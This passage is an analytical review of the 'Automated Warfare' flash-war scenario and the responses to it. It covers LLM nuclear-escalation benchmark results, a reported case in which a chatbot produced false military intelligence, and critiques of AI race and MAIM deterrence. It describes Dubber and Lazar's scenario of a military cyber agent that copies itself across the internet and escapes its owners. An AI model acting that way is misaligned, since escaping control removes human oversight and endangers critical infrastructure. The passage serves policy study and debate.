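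Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested single decisions on a much larger scale. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country the model advised and the framing of the danger. Eight models answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. Almost all of these answers recommended threats, and every model recommended use less than 2 percent of the time.

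The models' inconsistency is more relevant to the story. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who had seen such a model give sensible advice could not be sure of getting the same advice again. The average rate of nuclear recommendations also differed by country, at 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. But the questions were multiple-choice with no correct answers, and no human group answered them for comparison, so the results can't show whether the models were more dangerous than officials would be.

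Games and questions like these test what language models choose, either once or over several turns, but not what happens when a faulty sensor sets off one automated system, whose attack then sets off another.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military circulated a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The report had begun with a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

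According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command queried the chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI to help write up the result in the military's usual report format, which made it look like conventional work. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and called off the operation.

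CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is a judgement about what might have followed. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, did not immediately respond either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

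The case resembles the beginning of "Automated Warfare", where a machine's error gives a military a reason to attack. But people were in the loop throughout. They accepted the error, passed it on and planned an operation around it, and other people eventually caught it. There was time to catch it because a boarding takes preparation. If the operation had gone ahead, Chinese leaders would also have had time to decide on a response, so any war that followed would not have been a flash war.

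Keating considers the episode a textbook case of automation bias. That is plausible, but no one has reported what the analyst was thinking or exactly how officials discovered the mistake. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to question their sources. Schneider thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from. According to CNN, the military also has no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, so the next error might not go through the same check.

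Training may reduce the problem. Kahn (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with a demographically similar sample of the public from several countries. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, and their trust in decision-support systems was better calibrated. But they were answering a survey, which is much easier than questioning an official-looking report in the middle of a war.

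## How has the story been received?

There is very little published comment on "Automated Warfare" itself. Hendrycks has reprinted it, journalists have summarised the paper, and several researchers have criticised the paper or the idea of an AI arms race without discussing the story's plot. When the Center for AI Safety posted a summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, only one reader commented. That reader was worried about deliberate attacks rather than accidental wars, and feared that AI would erode humanitarian rules such as those against attacking civilian water supplies and power grids.

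### In the classroom and the press

The story has been reused most fully in teaching. Hendrycks reprinted it, with only a comma and a hyphen changed, in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a 2025 textbook for older undergraduates and postgraduates. It appears in the opening chapter, which he describes as brief and informal. Yoshua Bengio, Boaz Barak and a third computer scientist endorsed the book as a whole rather than the story in particular, and Barak allowed that readers might disagree with some of the arguments.

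A later chapter on safety engineering covers redundancy, separation of duties and fail-safes. The militaries in the story have none of these, so a lecturer could use the story as an exercise and ask students to identify the missing safeguards.

The *AI Race* page on the book's website has a simpler question, in which students name two reasons why automated warfare could make military conflict more likely. The model answer is that leaders face less scrutiny when they risk no soldiers' lives, and that automatic retaliation could turn accidents into "full-blown wars". The question doesn't require students to consider how likely such a war is or what might stop it.

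The Center for AI Safety left the story out of its own summary of the paper. The summary includes one line about conflicts spiralling out of control, a short passage on automated retaliation and flash wars, and the argument that rivals may accept a risk of extinction to avoid defeat. It omits the leaders' reluctance and the slow removal of people from the chain of command, which are much of what the story added to older accounts of flash war. The summary recommends redundancy, fail-safe design and loosely coupled systems to AI laboratories, but not to militaries.

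Journalists shortened the idea further. The Decoder's *The four categories of catastrophic AI risks* opened with the question of how the world will end, and gave "a form of automated warfare that spirals out of control" as its example of an AI race. The phrase closely follows the paper's executive summary, but in the summary accidents spiral out of control, so readers of the shorter version could not tell that the war begins with a mistake.

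FOX6's *Tech experts outline the four ways AI could spiral into worldwide catastrophes* (2023) was much longer, but it too omitted the story, and it did not mention automated retaliation. Its military section covered autonomous weapons and cyberattacks. It retold some of the paper's real cases, including the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway and the Soviet factories that made useless nails to meet their quotas. Hendrycks told Fox that he hoped the paper would be useful to government leaders.

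### Is the paper too vague about losing control?

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) criticize AI safety researchers for being vague about how people would lose control of AI. They say the 2023 paper offers only a "high-level conjecture" that a superintelligent AI would deceive people. This criticism concerns the paper's chapter on rogue AIs. It doesn't apply to "Automated Warfare", because the AI in that story deceives no one and need not be superintelligent, though the story is vague about weapons and timing.

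Two of their other points are more relevant to the story. They note that a physical weapon soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, so a single rogue machine is more like an industrial accident than a catastrophe. They also take the public statements of nuclear-armed states as a sign that governments do not want AI to control launches. The first point barely weakens the story, because whole militaries fight in its war and could keep supplying their weapons. The second makes a nuclear version of the story less likely, as long as governments keep their word.

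Dubber and Lazar are more worried about AI agents that plan and carry out military cyber operations by themselves. They expect states to aim such agents at electricity, fuel and water, because the threat of disrupting civilian life gives a government leverage over its rivals. A state might also use an agent as a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate without human input if an attack killed the country's leaders or cut the country off from cyberspace. This would appeal especially to smaller powers that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Rivalry would push states to deploy the agents before fully testing them.

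A cyber dead hand retaliates automatically, and the motive for building one is much the same as in the story. A false alarm is also easy to imagine, since a damaged undersea cable or a botched software update could cut a small country off without any attack. Dubber and Lazar do not develop this possibility. Their main fear is that an agent will copy itself across the internet and escape its owners. One country's agent could then do enormous harm even if no rival struck back. Fewer things therefore have to go wrong in their scenario than in the story, though it depends on an agent that can survive and spread unaided.

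Dubber and Lazar also propose different remedies. They want operators to divide critical networks into segments and to keep manual controls and offline backups. These measures would limit the damage from each attack, deliberate or mistaken, and might make leaders less afraid to wait before retaliating. They doubt a ban would work, because cyberweapons are cheap and deniable, and a state cannot show inspectors the software flaws it plans to exploit without making them useless. Code also leaks, as it did when a group called the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools from the NSA. This is a serious problem for the 2023 paper's call for cooperation, because the pressure to automate retaliation is strongest in cyberspace.

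### Does talk of a race make things worse?

Khlaaf and West (2025) work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of the technology industry. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations invoke a supposed arms race with China, along with speculative existential risks, to weaken the safety thresholds that already apply to nuclear and military systems. A threshold is the level of risk above which someone must act. Khlaaf and West think democratic institutions should set it, and engineers should then show that a given system meets it in a specific use. They say developers offer general test scores instead.

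They do not cite the 2023 paper. Their examples of the view that rapid adoption will secure America's advantage include a 2025 *TIME* article by Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. They are therefore criticizing later work rather than the story.

Much of what Khlaaf and West say would support the story. The story's leaders use a rival's expected behaviour to excuse an unsafe system, and they treat good planning as proof that the AI can recognise an attack. Khlaaf and West also give reasons to expect a malfunction: neural networks cope badly with situations unlike their training data, war produces many such situations, and errors accumulate when one system feeds its output to the next. But they would question the story's claim that AI reliably makes better decisions than officers, and they could fairly worry that some readers will take the race for granted and conclude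 that their own country should automate first.

They ask how safe is safe enough, which exposes a gap in the plot, because nobody in the story sets a limit of any kind. They reproduce an engineering scale on which a system at the strictest level may fail in at most 0.01 percent of the cases where it has to act. Suppose a retaliation system judges 1,000 ambiguous signals a year (an invented number) and has a 0.01 percent chance of mistaking each one for an attack. The chance of at least one false alarm is then about 10 percent in a year and 63 percent in ten years. An error rate acceptable in a factory could therefore be intolerable in a system with authority to start a war.

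Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that they wrote the story to discourage a race. They say that their aim is to ask "what could go wrong?", so some of their catastrophes are more likely than others and some could not happen together. Shortly before the story, they warn that military superiority does not guarantee security, since rivals catch up and everyone ends up at greater risk. They then call for cooperation, and elsewhere they recommend safety regulation. This is a good answer to the charge that they want faster military adoption. But a government cannot work out from the story what error rate to accept, because it gives no probabilities.

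Other critics accept many of the assumptions behind a race and still oppose it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would bring a decisive military advantage, and if states put survival first, then the race to build it would itself make war between great powers more likely.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make a related case about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent people at every kind of thinking. They cite the 2023 paper to support the premise that racing sacrifices safety. They argue that no full race to AGI was under way in 2025, and that a country acting as if one were might start it.

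They begin with a prisoner's dilemma and lower the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these payoffs, a country still never does worse by racing. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 either way, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The case for restraint therefore depends on their further claims that holding back makes the rival less likely to race and that cooperation has benefits of its own. The leaders in "Automated Warfare" never test whether their restraint would influence anyone.

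Both papers are about building powerful AI, whereas the story is about giving AI permission to fire. A country could win the contest to build powerful AI and still keep people in charge of retaliation. According to Luisa Rodriguez's summary of Paul Scharre's interview with 80,000 Hours, AI takes up only about 1 percent of the US defence budget, which is one reason he sees a contest over adoption rather than an arms race. That small share offers little reassurance about the story's scenario, since letting existing software launch existing weapons may require almost no spending. Scharre considers a total ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic and proposes "circuit breakers" instead, which are much better suited to the story's spiral of attacks.

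### From cooperation to threatened sabotage

In 2025 Hendrycks published "Superintelligence Strategy" with Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the AI data company Scale AI. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, the three propose a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to wreck the project, first through covert sabotage or cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing it. Because every major power would face this threat, none would go ahead.

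MAIM is less of a reversal than it looks, because it mostly addresses a different problem, though it relies much more on threats than the 2023 paper did. That paper called cooperation "paramount" and quoted Richard Danzig's warning that deterrence does not prevent accidents. MAIM is meant to deter a deliberate choice to build superintelligence, and threats can influence a choice. Nobody chooses the malfunction in "Automated Warfare", so there is no one to deter. MAIM is also an alternative to racing, which the 2023 paper opposed too. Any change of mind would be Hendrycks's alone, since Mazeika and Woodside did not co-write the strategy.

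The two problems occur together when a state is wrong about what its rival is doing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government that mistakenly believes a rival is training its most advanced AI in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work. To keep its threat credible, the government might fire missiles at the data centre and risk a nuclear war. Because this false alarm is about a project rather than an attack, and training a large model takes weeks or months, officials would have far more time to check than anyone in the story has. They would lose that time if they let software launch the sabotage as soon as it detected a forbidden project.

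Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see other ways for MAIM to fail. If developers learn to protect their data centres against hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles will remain. The scheme also works only if every important decision-maker knows about the threat and believes it, and in any crisis at least one of them may not. Better algorithms will eventually let developers manage without huge data centres, which would leave rivals with no obvious target. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still do not reject deterrence, because it might buy time for safety research and diplomacy. It would raise the risk of nuclear escalation, but so would a race to AGI, and they cannot say which would raise it more.
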